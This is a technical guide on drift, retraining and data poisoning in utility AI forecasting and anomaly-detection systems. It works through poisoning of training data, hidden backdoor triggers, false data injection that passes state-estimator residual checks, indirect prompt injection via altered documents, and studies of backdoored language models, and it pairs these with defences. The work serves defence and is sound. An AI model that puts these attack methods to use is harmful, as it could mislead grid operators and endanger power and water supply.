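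| Alarm threshold | Alarm after a steady rise to 2.6% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Day 3 | About 6 weeks |
| 2.0 | Day 6 | About 11 months |
| 3.0 | Day 9 | About 7 years |

Real errors are rarely independent, since a cold spell can spoil several forecasts in a row. False alarms will therefore be more frequent than this. They also add up across models, so a utility with 20 district forecasts and a threshold of 2.0 should expect about 22 false alarms a year. Engineers can choose the threshold by running the test on several years of past errors and counting how often the alarm would have sounded.

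The allowance also determines the smallest drift the test can reliably detect. If the error rises only to 2.2%, S falls by 0.05 on an average day and rarely gets far above zero. Missing a drift this small may be acceptable for total load, but a utility that is short of reserves could run a second test on under-forecasts alone, with a smaller allowance.

### Choosing a correction

An alarm shows that the model's errors have grown, but not why. Engineers should check the measuring chain and rule out tampering before updating the model with the new data.

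| What engineers find | First correction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor, unit or data feed has changed | Repair the feed or convert the readings | Retraining would build the fault into the model |
| A large customer has connected | Forecast its load separately | The customer may not keep to its schedule |
| Forecasts are off by a steady amount | Recalibrate | The correction may be wrong in other conditions |
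| The relation has changed | Retrain, with new inputs if necessary | The model may forget rare events |
| The trouble began with a new version | Roll back | The old version may not accept today's data |

Recalibration adjusts a model's output without changing the model. If forecasts near a 10,000 MW peak have been about 3% too low for a month, engineers can multiply them by 1.03. But if the missing load is a 300 MW data centre that runs all night, this correction is too small when demand is low. When the forecast for the rest of the network is 6,000 MW, it adds only 180 MW, which leaves the total forecast 120 MW too low. Adding 300 MW at all hours works better. CAISO keeps load that doesn't follow weather or time of day out of its standard forecasts and models it separately. It can also add schedules from customers, such as one with a battery of about 100 MW.

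#### Retraining on a schedule or a trigger

More frequent retraining doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that periodic retraining was at least as accurate as continuous retraining on retail sales data. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that retraining less often could cut computing costs by up to 75%. Updating a model only when a detector finds drift can also save effort. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the workload of cloud computers, this approach gave more than half the benefit of constant updating at a fifth of the cost.

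These studies are about shops and computers, and most of the savings they measure are in computing. For a utility, testing the new version usually costs more than the computing. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) proposes weighing an update's expected benefit against its cost. If drift costs $2,000 a day and a tested update costs $30,000, an update that removes the drift pays for itself in 15 days.

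Retraining triggered by a drift detector suits sudden changes, but a regular schedule is better for slow, continual ones such as the growth of rooftop solar. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, point out that a detector is of limited use when drift never stops, because it should always be signalling. Most utilities will want both methods, for example retraining each spring and autumn and investigating any alarm in between.

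Some operators retrain their models much more often. ERCOT trains its large-load models every day, and *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes an automated system that checks new SCADA and weather data, retrains the model and can replace it when accuracy falls. Reviewing a new model by hand every day is impractical, so software should run a fixed set of tests and keep the previous version if the new one fails or if their forecasts differ by more than a set amount.

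#### The data window

Training a model only on recent data fits it to the network as it is now but gives it fewer kinds of weather to learn from. Markovic (2025), in *Forecasting Data Center Load for Operations*, made day-ahead forecasts of a data centre's load with one model trained on the latest 180 days and another trained on all past data, which grew to 330 days. Both had an average error of 0.7%, compared with 0.9% for a simple forecast based on recent load.

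That result probably doesn't apply to a whole city. The data-centre models didn't use weather, but a city forecast needs to, and the 180 days before 1 October include no winter data to train on. A compromise is to keep old data but give it less weight. Obst and colleagues tried weights that shrank exponentially with age, which reduced the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83% to 3.94%.

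If the change was sudden, engineers can look for the date it happened. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) combines a method for finding such dates with selective retraining, and tests the combination on data that include real electricity use. Records from before the change may need less weight when the model is retrained.

#### Running versions side by side and rolling back

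The old version should keep running while the new one goes through shadow mode and the same bad-day tests that the original tool went through. A utility can also keep several models running permanently. ERCOT publishes seven-day load forecasts from each of its models by weather zone, which makes it easy to see when one model's forecast differs from the others.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the model, and it helps only when the new version caused the problem. In Texas in December 2022, a software upgrade caused forecasts to count holidays twice, so an earlier version might have avoided that error. Rolling back would not have helped during the French lockdown, because every earlier version had also been trained on data from normal conditions. If no version is accurate enough, the utility has to withdraw the tool.

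### Why retraining can forget rare events

One way retraining can remove rare events from a model is by dropping them from the data window. Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021, so a model that trains on the latest five years of data lost it in February 2026. The forecasts for March would not have shown the loss.

When engineers update a neural network with new data alone, the update can overwrite what the network learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) explains that a model that adapts quickly may lose useful knowledge, while one that retains it may fail when conditions change.

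He and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 95 customers and generators. They trained models on the first 104 days, updated them over about 570 days, and tested them on the last 31. Forgetting was the rise in error on the first 104 days:

forgetting = (updated model's error ÷ original model's error) − 1

| | Error in the last 31 days, as a share of capacity | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 16.5% | – |
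| Updated with the method that forgot least | 15.2% | 34% |
| Updated with the method that forecast best | 13.5% | 208% |

The method with the best forecasts had roughly tripled its errors on the oldest data. Recent accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model can still forecast well in a storm like one in its older data. However, the first 104 days didn't cover a full year, so the model without updates may have done badly partly because it had no training data from some seasons. The test was also short, at one month.

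Updating a model on new data doesn't always make it forget what it learned earlier. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found almost no forgetting when it updated an electricity forecaster in stages, and errors on earlier periods sometimes fell slightly. But these errors were averaged over whole periods, which could hide a loss of accuracy on a few extreme days.

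The usual protection is replay, which mixes old examples into each update. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) does this for a model that estimates power flows, because switching and outages keep changing the network it represents. It picks the old examples at random, but a random sample would contain few storms, since three storm days in five years are less than 0.2% of the data. A utility should deliberately choose storms, freezes and major outages, include some in every update, and reserve the others as a permanent test. A new version that does worse than the old one on the test events shouldn't enter service, even if it performs well on recent data.

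*Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that automatic model updates can be unreliable in extreme events, when useful examples are scarce, outcomes may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. The French case shows that fast adaptation can also help a great deal. During an emergency, operators could compare forecasts from the updating model and a frozen version, and treat a widening gap as a reason to add reserves.

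### How operators' actions change the data

An accurate forecast can look wrong after an operator acts on it. Suppose a model predicts a peak of 10,400 MW. The operator pays large customers to use 300 MW less, and the measured peak is 10,100 MW. The log shows an over-forecast of 3%, although the peak would have been 10,400 MW if the operator had not acted.

Retraining on measured demand would bias the model's forecasts downward, as would retraining on records from hours when the utility disconnected customers. The following summer the model may predict only 10,100 MW, and the operator may see no need to ask customers to reduce their use. To prevent this, the utility should record the time and size of each action and add the reduction back to measured demand before it scores or retrains the model. The result will still be an estimate, because nobody can measure exactly what customers would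 have used.

CAISO is changing how it handles such reductions for its neighbours. Under the existing process, it must include reductions of at least 5% of forecast demand in the forecast, and it evaluates smaller ones case by case. Its new automated service includes them all by default.

Customers react to forecasts as well. In Texas, large customers can lower their transmission charges by using less power at the monthly system peaks from June to September. Butler explains that cryptocurrency mines cut their load much more on days when they expect such a peak than on other days. ERCOT's model therefore has to predict when market participants expect the peak, which may differ from when it occurs. If enough customers respond to a forecast peak, the actual peak may fall on a different day.

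The same problem is more dangerous in fault prediction. When a model flags a transformer and a crew repairs it in time, the transformer doesn't fail, and a careless record-keeper may log the warning as a false alarm. A model retrained on such records learns to ignore the signs that led to the repair. Crews should report what they found, and engineers should mark a confirmed defect as a correct warning. If the crew replaced the part without inspecting it, engineers should label the case "unknown".

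### Version records and silent updates

Engineers can't trace an error to its cause unless they know which model produced it and from what data. An expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to log a system's inputs and outputs with their times, and to keep a known good state that they can restore. For each version, the record should include:

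- the model file and the software that prepares its inputs
- the dates and sources of the training data, with any days that engineers removed or corrected
- each input's sensor, unit and supplier
- the test results, including those for storms and other rare events
- who approved the version, and when it entered and left service

Each output should include the model's version number. The record should also list changes outside the model, such as a replaced sensor or a new weather supplier, because they can alter the forecasts just as much.

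If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should require notice of every update and let the utility stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Engineers should still check for unannounced changes, which they can do by storing 50 complete sets of inputs, sending them to the tool every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. If a stored case gave 9,850 MW yesterday and 9,910 MW today, something in the tool has changed, because the inputs are the same. Tools that learn continuously will fail this check because their answers are meant to change, so the utility can instead limit how far the answers may move. Language models can word the same answer differently each time, so engineers have to ask each question several times and check the facts in the replies.

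In the cumulative-sum test, the last day on which S was zero is a rough date for the start of the drift, so engineers can check the version record for changes around that day. Suppose the alarm sounds on 14 March and S was last zero on 8 March. If the record shows that the weather supplier introduced a new model on 9 March, engineers can investigate that model first.

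## How training and operational data can be poisoned

If a load forecast becomes 600 MW too low on hot afternoons, the model may have drifted, or somebody may have changed its training data. The two can look identical in the control room, but drift causes errors wherever conditions have changed, while an attacker can choose when the errors appear and would probably choose a day when the utility is short of power.

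### Four kinds of attack

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls and knows. Four kinds of data attack matter most in a control room:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The historian, the labels or an outside data supplier, before the next training run | Normal outputs, except in the conditions the attacker chose |
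| Hidden trigger planted in training | The training data or the model, and later some of the live inputs | Normal outputs until the trigger appears |
| False live measurements | Meters, communication links, SCADA or an outside data feed | A plausible but false picture, until the false readings stop |
| Altered documents | The library that a language-model assistant searches | A fluent answer, perhaps with a link to the altered page |

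NIST separates availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers in only a few cases. Engineers can usually detect availability poisoning from ordinary accuracy scores. Targeted poisoning barely affects those scores and is much harder to defend against.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern in the inputs that switches on a wrong output. For example, a model might forecast solar power normally for months, then forecast far too much when a certain sequence of readings appears. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the live inputs. But the attacker may not need to know much about the model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the whole training set but knows nothing about the model's design, as could happen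 when a company trains its own model on outside data.

NIST uses the term "evasion" for feeding false inputs to a trained model. The state estimator doesn't learn from data, so false data injection against it falls outside the taxonomy, though it can mislead the operator in the same way. Some of these attacks don't require breaking into the utility. In Chen, Tan and Zhang's *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), false temperatures from online weather services were enough to push load forecasts up or down. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) applies this kind of attack to the forecasts a utility uses when it restores supply after a blackout. The attacker can only send queries to the forecasting model and alter public inputs such as weather data.

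Altered documents can mislead a language-model assistant in two ways. If somebody changes a valve number in a procedure, the assistant may repeat the wrong number. A document can also contain instructions to the model, such as to leave out a warning. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. In both cases the model is unchanged, and restoring the document fixes the problem. If the utility has meanwhile trained a model on the altered document, that model's training data is also poisoned.

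### A large error behind a small average

Suppose a load forecast learns from 1,000 hours of records, of which 100 are hot, and the true load in every hot hour is 10,000 MW. An attacker lowers the recorded load by 20%, to 8,000 MW, in 30 of the hot hours. If the model learns the average load in hot hours, it will forecast

(70 × 10,000 + 30 × 8,000) ÷ 100 = 9,400 MW

This is 600 MW, or 6%, too low. Yet the attacker has changed only 3% of hours, so the overall average load falls by about 0.6% if the other hours have similar loads, or 0.8% if mild hours average only 7,000 MW. An engineer comparing the average with last year's would probably attribute such a small change to the weather.

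NIST uses the term "subpopulation poisoning" for an attack on one group of cases. The number of records the attacker must change depends on the size of that group, not the size of the whole data set. If the utility added 9,000 mild hours to the training data, the same 30 false records would still lower the hot-hour forecast by 600 MW, but the overall average would move by only about 0.06%.

Testing could miss the problem too. If engineers set aside some of the same records for testing, about 30% of the hot test hours will also be false. The forecast will be 600 MW too low in the true hours and 1,400 MW too high in the false ones:

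0.7 × 600 − 0.3 × 1,400 = 0

A test for bias would therefore detect none. But the average size of the error in hot hours would be 840 MW, which is a good reason to investigate and another reason to score hot days separately.

Once the model is in service, the cumulative-sum test used for drift would detect the error quickly. A daily error of 6% would raise S from zero to 3.75, above the threshold of 2.0. But the alarm would come only after the first hot day, when the utility would already have needed the missing 600 MW.

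A real attack would probably do less damage than in this example. Most load forecasts also use the previous day's load, which would correct part of the error starting on the second hot day. A model that learned the median hot-hour load instead of the average would still forecast 10,000 MW.

### False measurements that pass the consistency check

State estimators look for bad readings by checking whether the measurements agree with one another. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker can falsify several measurements together so that they agree as well as the true ones did.

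Their proof uses a simplified linear model of the network:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the true state of the network and e is the meters' errors. The matrix H describes how each measurement depends on the state, given which lines are connected and their electrical properties. The residual is the difference between the measurements and the values they should have in the state x̂ that fits them best:

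r = z − Hx̂

If the residual as a whole exceeds a threshold, the estimator reports bad data. Now suppose the attacker adds an error of the form Hc, where c is any change to the state. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The false measurements describe a possible but incorrect state of the network and leave the residual unchanged, so they pass the check if the true measurements did.

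In a simple example, lines A and B carry power into a substation. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures their total. All three meters are equally accurate, but ordinary errors make the third reading differ from the sum of the other two by 3 MW.

| | Line A | Line B | Total | Estimated flow on line A | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 200 MW | 150 MW | 353 MW | 201 MW | 3 |
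| Line A falsified | 170 MW | 150 MW | 353 MW | 181 MW | 363 |
| Line A and total falsified | 170 MW | 150 MW | 323 MW | 171 MW | 3 |

Changing one reading makes the state estimator's residual far larger, but changing two by the same 30 MW leaves it unchanged, and the operator sees a line with 30 MW more spare capacity than it has. Any AI tool that uses the estimator's results will make the same mistake, so its agreement with the estimator is not evidence that the readings are correct.

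In simulations on a 300-bus test network with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to change one chosen part of the estimated state by a chosen amount. The attacker must control the right 10 and know H, the matrix that relates the network's state to its meter readings.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both requirements are hard to meet. H changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or trips, and normally only the control centre has the current version. An attacker using an old version could produce readings that no longer agree. Many of the meters are inside protected substations, so the attacker must get into the substations or alter the readings on their way to the estimator. An attacker who can reach only some of the meters may be unable to produce false readings that pass. In the small example, an attacker who controls only the meter on line A can't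 lower its reading by 30 MW without making the disagreement far larger.

The attack may also be less effective on large networks, which depart from the linear model, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. However, later research has reduced how much attackers need to know about the network. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) cites several attacks designed for incomplete information, or none. Machine learning can detect false data that pass the conventional check, but Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) point out in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that a further small change to the data can hide the attack from these detectors as well.

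### Experiments on anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns normal operation from its training data, so an attacker can weaken it by adding abnormal records to that data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors this way on data from a water-treatment testbed. They added attack records to the training data as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean records. They chose the attack records at random in some tests and chose those closest to normal operation in others. They also ran tests in which they added random noise to normal records instead.

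The researchers scored each detector by F1, which is low if either many alarms are false or many attacks go unnoticed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows five of the detectors:

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack records missed with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 in any test |
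|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local density (LOF) | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Distance to similar records (KNN) | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The neural network had the best score on clean data, but its score fell to about 0.440 after adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records. LOF fell to about 0.398 and KNN to 0.335. Four simpler detectors, including PCA and the isolation forest, never lost more than 0.068. Random noise made little difference to any detector, though the researchers tried only one noise level.

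A utility therefore can't choose a detector by its score on clean data alone. By these figures, PCA has a better expected score than LSTM-AE when the chance of contamination exceeds about 17%, and a worse one below that, assuming that contamination always causes the worst drop in score. The isolation forest is a poor choice in most cases because it misses two in five attack records even without contamination.

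The data came from one testbed. The attack was fairly crude, so a cleverer attacker might do more damage to the detectors that held up well. The researchers also set alarm thresholds with clean data, which a utility with a compromised historian might not have. For every detector except LSTM-AE, they split the records randomly between training and testing, which can inflate the clean scores.

An attacker can also poison detectors that keep learning in service. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines an attacker who shifts a sensor's readings gradually, so that after each retraining the detector treats a little more of the planned attack as normal. To the operator, the shift would look like ordinary sensor drift.

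### Experiments on forecasts

Researchers have also poisoned load forecasts. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of the threat to power grids, describes a study that altered the load records, the temperature records or both. The forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases, even with software in place to detect tampering.

In the most detailed recent experiment, Chen, Xie and colleagues (*Mind the Intention*, 2026) planted a hidden trigger in forecasts of solar power and other small-scale resources. They fed the forecasts to software that made three kinds of decision on four simulated distribution networks, with 13 to 123 buses. They designed the false forecasts to make those decisions as costly as possible, rather than simply to maximize forecast error.

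Without the trigger, the poisoned model was almost as accurate as a clean one. On the 33-bus network, its mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for the clean model. When the trigger was present, the resulting generation and storage schedules cost on average 18.5% more than the best possible schedule, compared with 1.3% more for the clean model. Two anomaly detectors were barely better than guessing at identifying the poisoned data.

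In one case, the model forecast too much solar power, so the software didn't charge the batteries enough, bought power when it was expensive and interrupted electric car charging. The voltage equipment's settings didn't change. In the scheduling task, violations of voltage limits or other constraints rose from 0.07% to only 0.28% of cases, so the main damage there was financial. But if the network couldn't interrupt car charging, the software found no workable solution.

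These results probably overstate what an intruder in the historian could do. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design, but their method trains the forecasting model together with the trigger, which puts the attacker closer to the position of a dishonest vendor. The simulation also had no operator to notice that the solar forecast was far above the measured output.

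*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports that a hidden trigger also worked on models that detect and locate faults after 10% of their training data was poisoned. In five years of hourly records, that would be about 4,400 hours, which is a lot of data to change unnoticed.

### Poisoned language models

Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

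The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This result does not establish 250 as a general threshold. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a different attack in which the share of poisoned examples mattered, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

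The evidence also conflicts on whether later training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors survived several stages of clean training in models built to carry out computer commands.

Few utilities will train a language model from scratch, but some may fine-tune one by training it further on their own procedures and logs. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that testing a doubtful batch of examples by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone can miss a backdoor.

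In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

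Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists don't show whether German goes with the number task or the name Michael, because the two always occur together. A model trained only on those lists mostly links German to the task. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, so adding them would lead the model to link German to the name. In the same way, a contractor's maintenance logs might seem harmless when tested alone but create a backdoor once the utility mixed them with its own logs.

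The effect also appeared in an image classifier, which misread digits marked with a white patch 9.8% of the time after training with poisoned images, and 60.5% of the time once the researchers added clean images of the same kind. But the models were small, the researchers built the data sets themselves, and none of the experiments involved forecasting. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones.

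An attacker who can edit the utility's document library does not need to do any of this. Altering one procedure could be enough to mislead an assistant, and the change would take effect the next time an operator asked about that procedure.

### Real incidents and more ordinary threats

None of these works documents a confirmed case of poisoning of a utility's AI. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) comes closest, briefly mentioning a 2018 cyberattack on a major American load-forecasting provider, but it gives no details and doesn't call the attack poisoning. The evidence for the threat therefore comes from experiments. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a utility could easily mistake a poisoned model for one that had drifted, and many keep too few records to tell the difference.

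Attackers have already caused blackouts through ordinary intrusion, without corrupting a model. In December 2015, they broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies, took control of operators' workstations and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. An attacker who can already open breakers has little reason to alter training records and then wait months for the next retraining and a heat wave.

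Poisoning makes more sense for people who can reach the data but not the controls. They might work for a weather supplier or a model vendor, or have access to a copy of the historian on the utility's office network. A power trader could profit from forecasts that are wrong on predictable days. An intruder might also poison a detector so that it misses a later attack on the equipment.

Accidental bad data is probably the most common of the three problems. For example, most of the pricing anomalies that ERCOT staff investigated came from bad inputs. Accidents can also do the same damage as an attack. The attack records that Ozbek and colleagues added could equally have come from an archive in which somebody forgot to label an earlier attack.

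Accidental errors usually do less harm than a deliberate attack on the same number of records, because nobody chooses which records they affect. If a faulty meter lowered the load by 20% in 30 of the 1,000 hours at random, only about three of those hours would be hot, and the hot-hour forecast would be 60 MW too low instead of 600 MW. But errors aren't always random. Meters can fail in extreme heat, and disconnecting customers in a freeze lowers the recorded load.

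Most utilities should therefore deal with ordinary intrusion and bad data first, particularly since restricting access to the historian and checking its records also make poisoning harder. Poisoning needs separate attention when a tool retrains automatically, when outsiders supply its training data, or when its outputs take effect before an operator checks them.

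## Protecting data and telling tampering from drift

Someone can change a measurement at any point between the sensor and the model, and no single control protects the whole route. Suppose the flow meter on a water tank's outlet reports 300 cubic metres (m³) in an hour when 450 m³ left the tank. A demand model will later learn from that reading.

### From the meter to the model

The reading first travels to SCADA. With an authenticated protocol, the meter attaches a code that only a device with the right key can produce, so the receiving computer can reject forged or altered messages. Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over twenty years, but many utilities still use older ones without this protection, according to CISA guidance of February 2026 reported by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators and found that the obstacles were cost, complexity and operational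 risk, not a lack of technology, as summarized in WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*. A utility can instead put a gateway in front of old equipment to authenticate its traffic, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* warns that this doesn't protect messages beyond the gateway's coverage.

Authentication can't show that a reading is true. If the outlet meter is worn, or somebody warms a thermometer with a hairdryer, the false value still carries a valid authentication code.

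SCADA then writes the reading to the historian. Few people need to change old readings, so the utility can let SCADA add records, give the training software read-only access, and require a second person to approve corrections. These limits stop badly written scripts and most outsiders. They are less effective against people allowed to make corrections, or an intruder who has stolen their accounts.

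AI models are usually trained outside the control network. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out through one-way transfers and audited staging areas, so that the AI system has no standing connection back in. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also advises utilities to start every connection from inside the OT network. The strictest version is a data diode, hardware that can send data in only one direction. T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, an opinion article by a designer of such systems, mentions a pipeline operator that sends SCADA data out to its analytics with nothing coming back.

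One-way transfer protects pumps and breakers from an intruder in the analytics system, but it doesn't protect the training data, because false readings pass through as easily as true ones. If the trained model runs inside the control network, somebody still has to bring in each new version.

Engineers can make a signed snapshot of a training set when they assemble it. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the data, and a responsible person signs it with a private key. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision too. It also advises stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check. If a utility signs July's records at the start of August, the check will expose a change made in October but not one made in July,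 before anybody signed.

A failed check shows only that something changed, and utilities correct meter data all the time. Engineers therefore also need data provenance, a record of which meter each reading came from, which systems handled it, and who corrected it, when and why. NSA recommends an append-only record, in which nobody can alter or delete old entries. Such a record can still contain a dishonest reason for a correction, and it misses anything that happened before the first entry.

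The finished model file also needs a signature, which the control-room computer checks before loading the file. A valid signature confirms that engineers approved the file, but its training data or the live measurements it receives could still be false.

### Physical limits and balances

Engineers have to compare a reading with physical limits and other instruments to judge whether it is plausible. A tank's level can't be negative or above the overflow, and it can't rise faster than the pumps can fill it. These limits catch broken sensors and wrong units, but an attacker can keep false readings within them.

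A balance is stricter. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level:

gap = inflow − outflow − area × change in level

Suppose the tank covers 500 m². In one hour, the inlet meter records 400 m³, the outlet meter records 300 m³ and the level falls by 10 cm.

gap = 400 − 300 − 500 × (−0.10) = 150 m³

If each flow meter has a typical error of 1% and each of the two level readings has a typical error of 1 cm, or 5 m³, the typical error in the gap is

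√(4² + 3² + 5² + 5²) = 8.7 m³

An alarm limit of three times that, 26 m³, would rarely give a false alarm, and 150 m³ is far above it. But the balance doesn't show which instrument is wrong, or whether the tank is leaking. The meters in the five districts that the tank supplies add up to 447 m³, so the outlet meter is probably wrong.

A smaller error of 20 m³ an hour would pass the hourly check, but it adds up to 480 m³ over a day. A daily check would catch that. If about 8,400 m³ flows in and out each day, the daily limit is about 360 m³, even allowing for ordinary meter errors that persist all day. An attacker who also controls the level sensor could eliminate the discrepancy by reporting a rise of 20 cm.

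The same method works for power entering and leaving a substation. A gas balance also has to include the gas stored in the pipe, which increases with pressure.

If the district meters share a radio link and a computer with the outlet meter, one intruder could alter all their readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, and even their own senses. Sending a crew with a portable flow meter is slow, but the meter's reading is very hard to falsify remotely.

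### How well automatic checks work

Liang (2026), in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, planted faults in a year of hourly electricity readings from twelve buildings. Liang then trained the same models on clean, faulty and repaired data. Faults in only 0.10% of the training rows raised one model's error by 86%, and automatic checks and repairs brought it back to the clean level. With faults in 1.6% of rows, the unprotected model's error was 4.4 times that of a simple rule that reused the previous week's load. The checks caught most of those faults:

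| Planted fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Missing or negative value, or wrong unit | 100% |
| Eight hours of zeros | 98% |
| Spike | 93% |
| Value stuck for eight hours | 68% |

Stuck values were the hardest to catch because some healthy meters also repeat a value for hours. The checks also reduced the training data by 4–7%, which the software withheld as doubtful. These faults simulate accidental errors, and an attacker would choose less obvious values. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a poisoning method that distorted load forecasts even when an anomaly detector screened the data first.

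*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for live inputs that also repairs suspicious readings, using a similar clean period from the same customer as a guide. Its F1 score was above 0.91 on every combination of data and attack, and repairs cut the distortion in the inputs by up to 83%. Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, which is fast enough for a forecast that updates every hour. However, the detector needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it may do worse against new kinds of attack.

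### Limiting the weight of any one source

Some false records will get through, so the training method should limit the damage they do. For example, if three weather suppliers report 31°C, 32°C and 24°C, the average is 29°C but the median is 31°C, and a single bad supplier can't move the median far. This protection disappears if two of the suppliers resell the same forecast.

Robust regression applies a similar idea to individual records. The method in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* pulls outlying loads towards the fitted value instead of deleting them. If a record lies a distance r from the fit, and r is greater than √δ, the method treats the distance as

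adjusted distance = δ ÷ r

With δ set to 60,000, a load 300 MW below the fit counts as 200 MW below, and one 2,000 MW below counts as only 30. On clean data from New England, the method was about as accurate as ordinary regression. Another approach, from *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020), weights each record by how likely it is to be normal. It cut the squared error by up to 76% compared with an undefended model.

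Robust training fails when most of the records in the group that a forecast depends on are false. If a model learns the median load from 100 hot hours, 30 false records barely affect it, but 51 determine the result, even though they make up only about 5% of a 1,000-hour dataset. A real record-breaking freeze also lies far from the model's fit, so robust training may discount the days when the utility most needs a good forecast. Engineers should exempt extreme days from this discounting when independent meters confirm them.

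*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTime, a newer defence that looks for hidden triggers before training. An attacker who plants a trigger must also plant the false outcome that the model should learn to associate with it, usually many times. SafeTime therefore searches for outcomes that recur more often than the daily cycle can explain, then replaces the suspicious series with estimates based on the other series. It found 99.8% of the attacked series in traffic, weather and electricity data, and reduced the average effect of one well-known attack by 98%. When an attacker could test each poison against the defence first, SafeTime still found 351 of 352 attacked series.

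SafeTime assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the series and that the remaining series can be used to predict the compromised ones. It would offer little protection to a utility with three meters, or to one whose entire historian is compromised.

### A test set that retraining can't touch

The permanent test set of storms and other rare events, which is never used for training, should also include ordinary days. Engineers should check its readings against independent meters before signing it. The training software should not be able to write to the test set. Ideally, it should not be able to read the set either, and a separate computer should return only the scores.

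In the earlier poisoning example, false records in the test data hid the model's bias. A clean, protected test set would expose the bias, and the utility could reject the model before it entered service.

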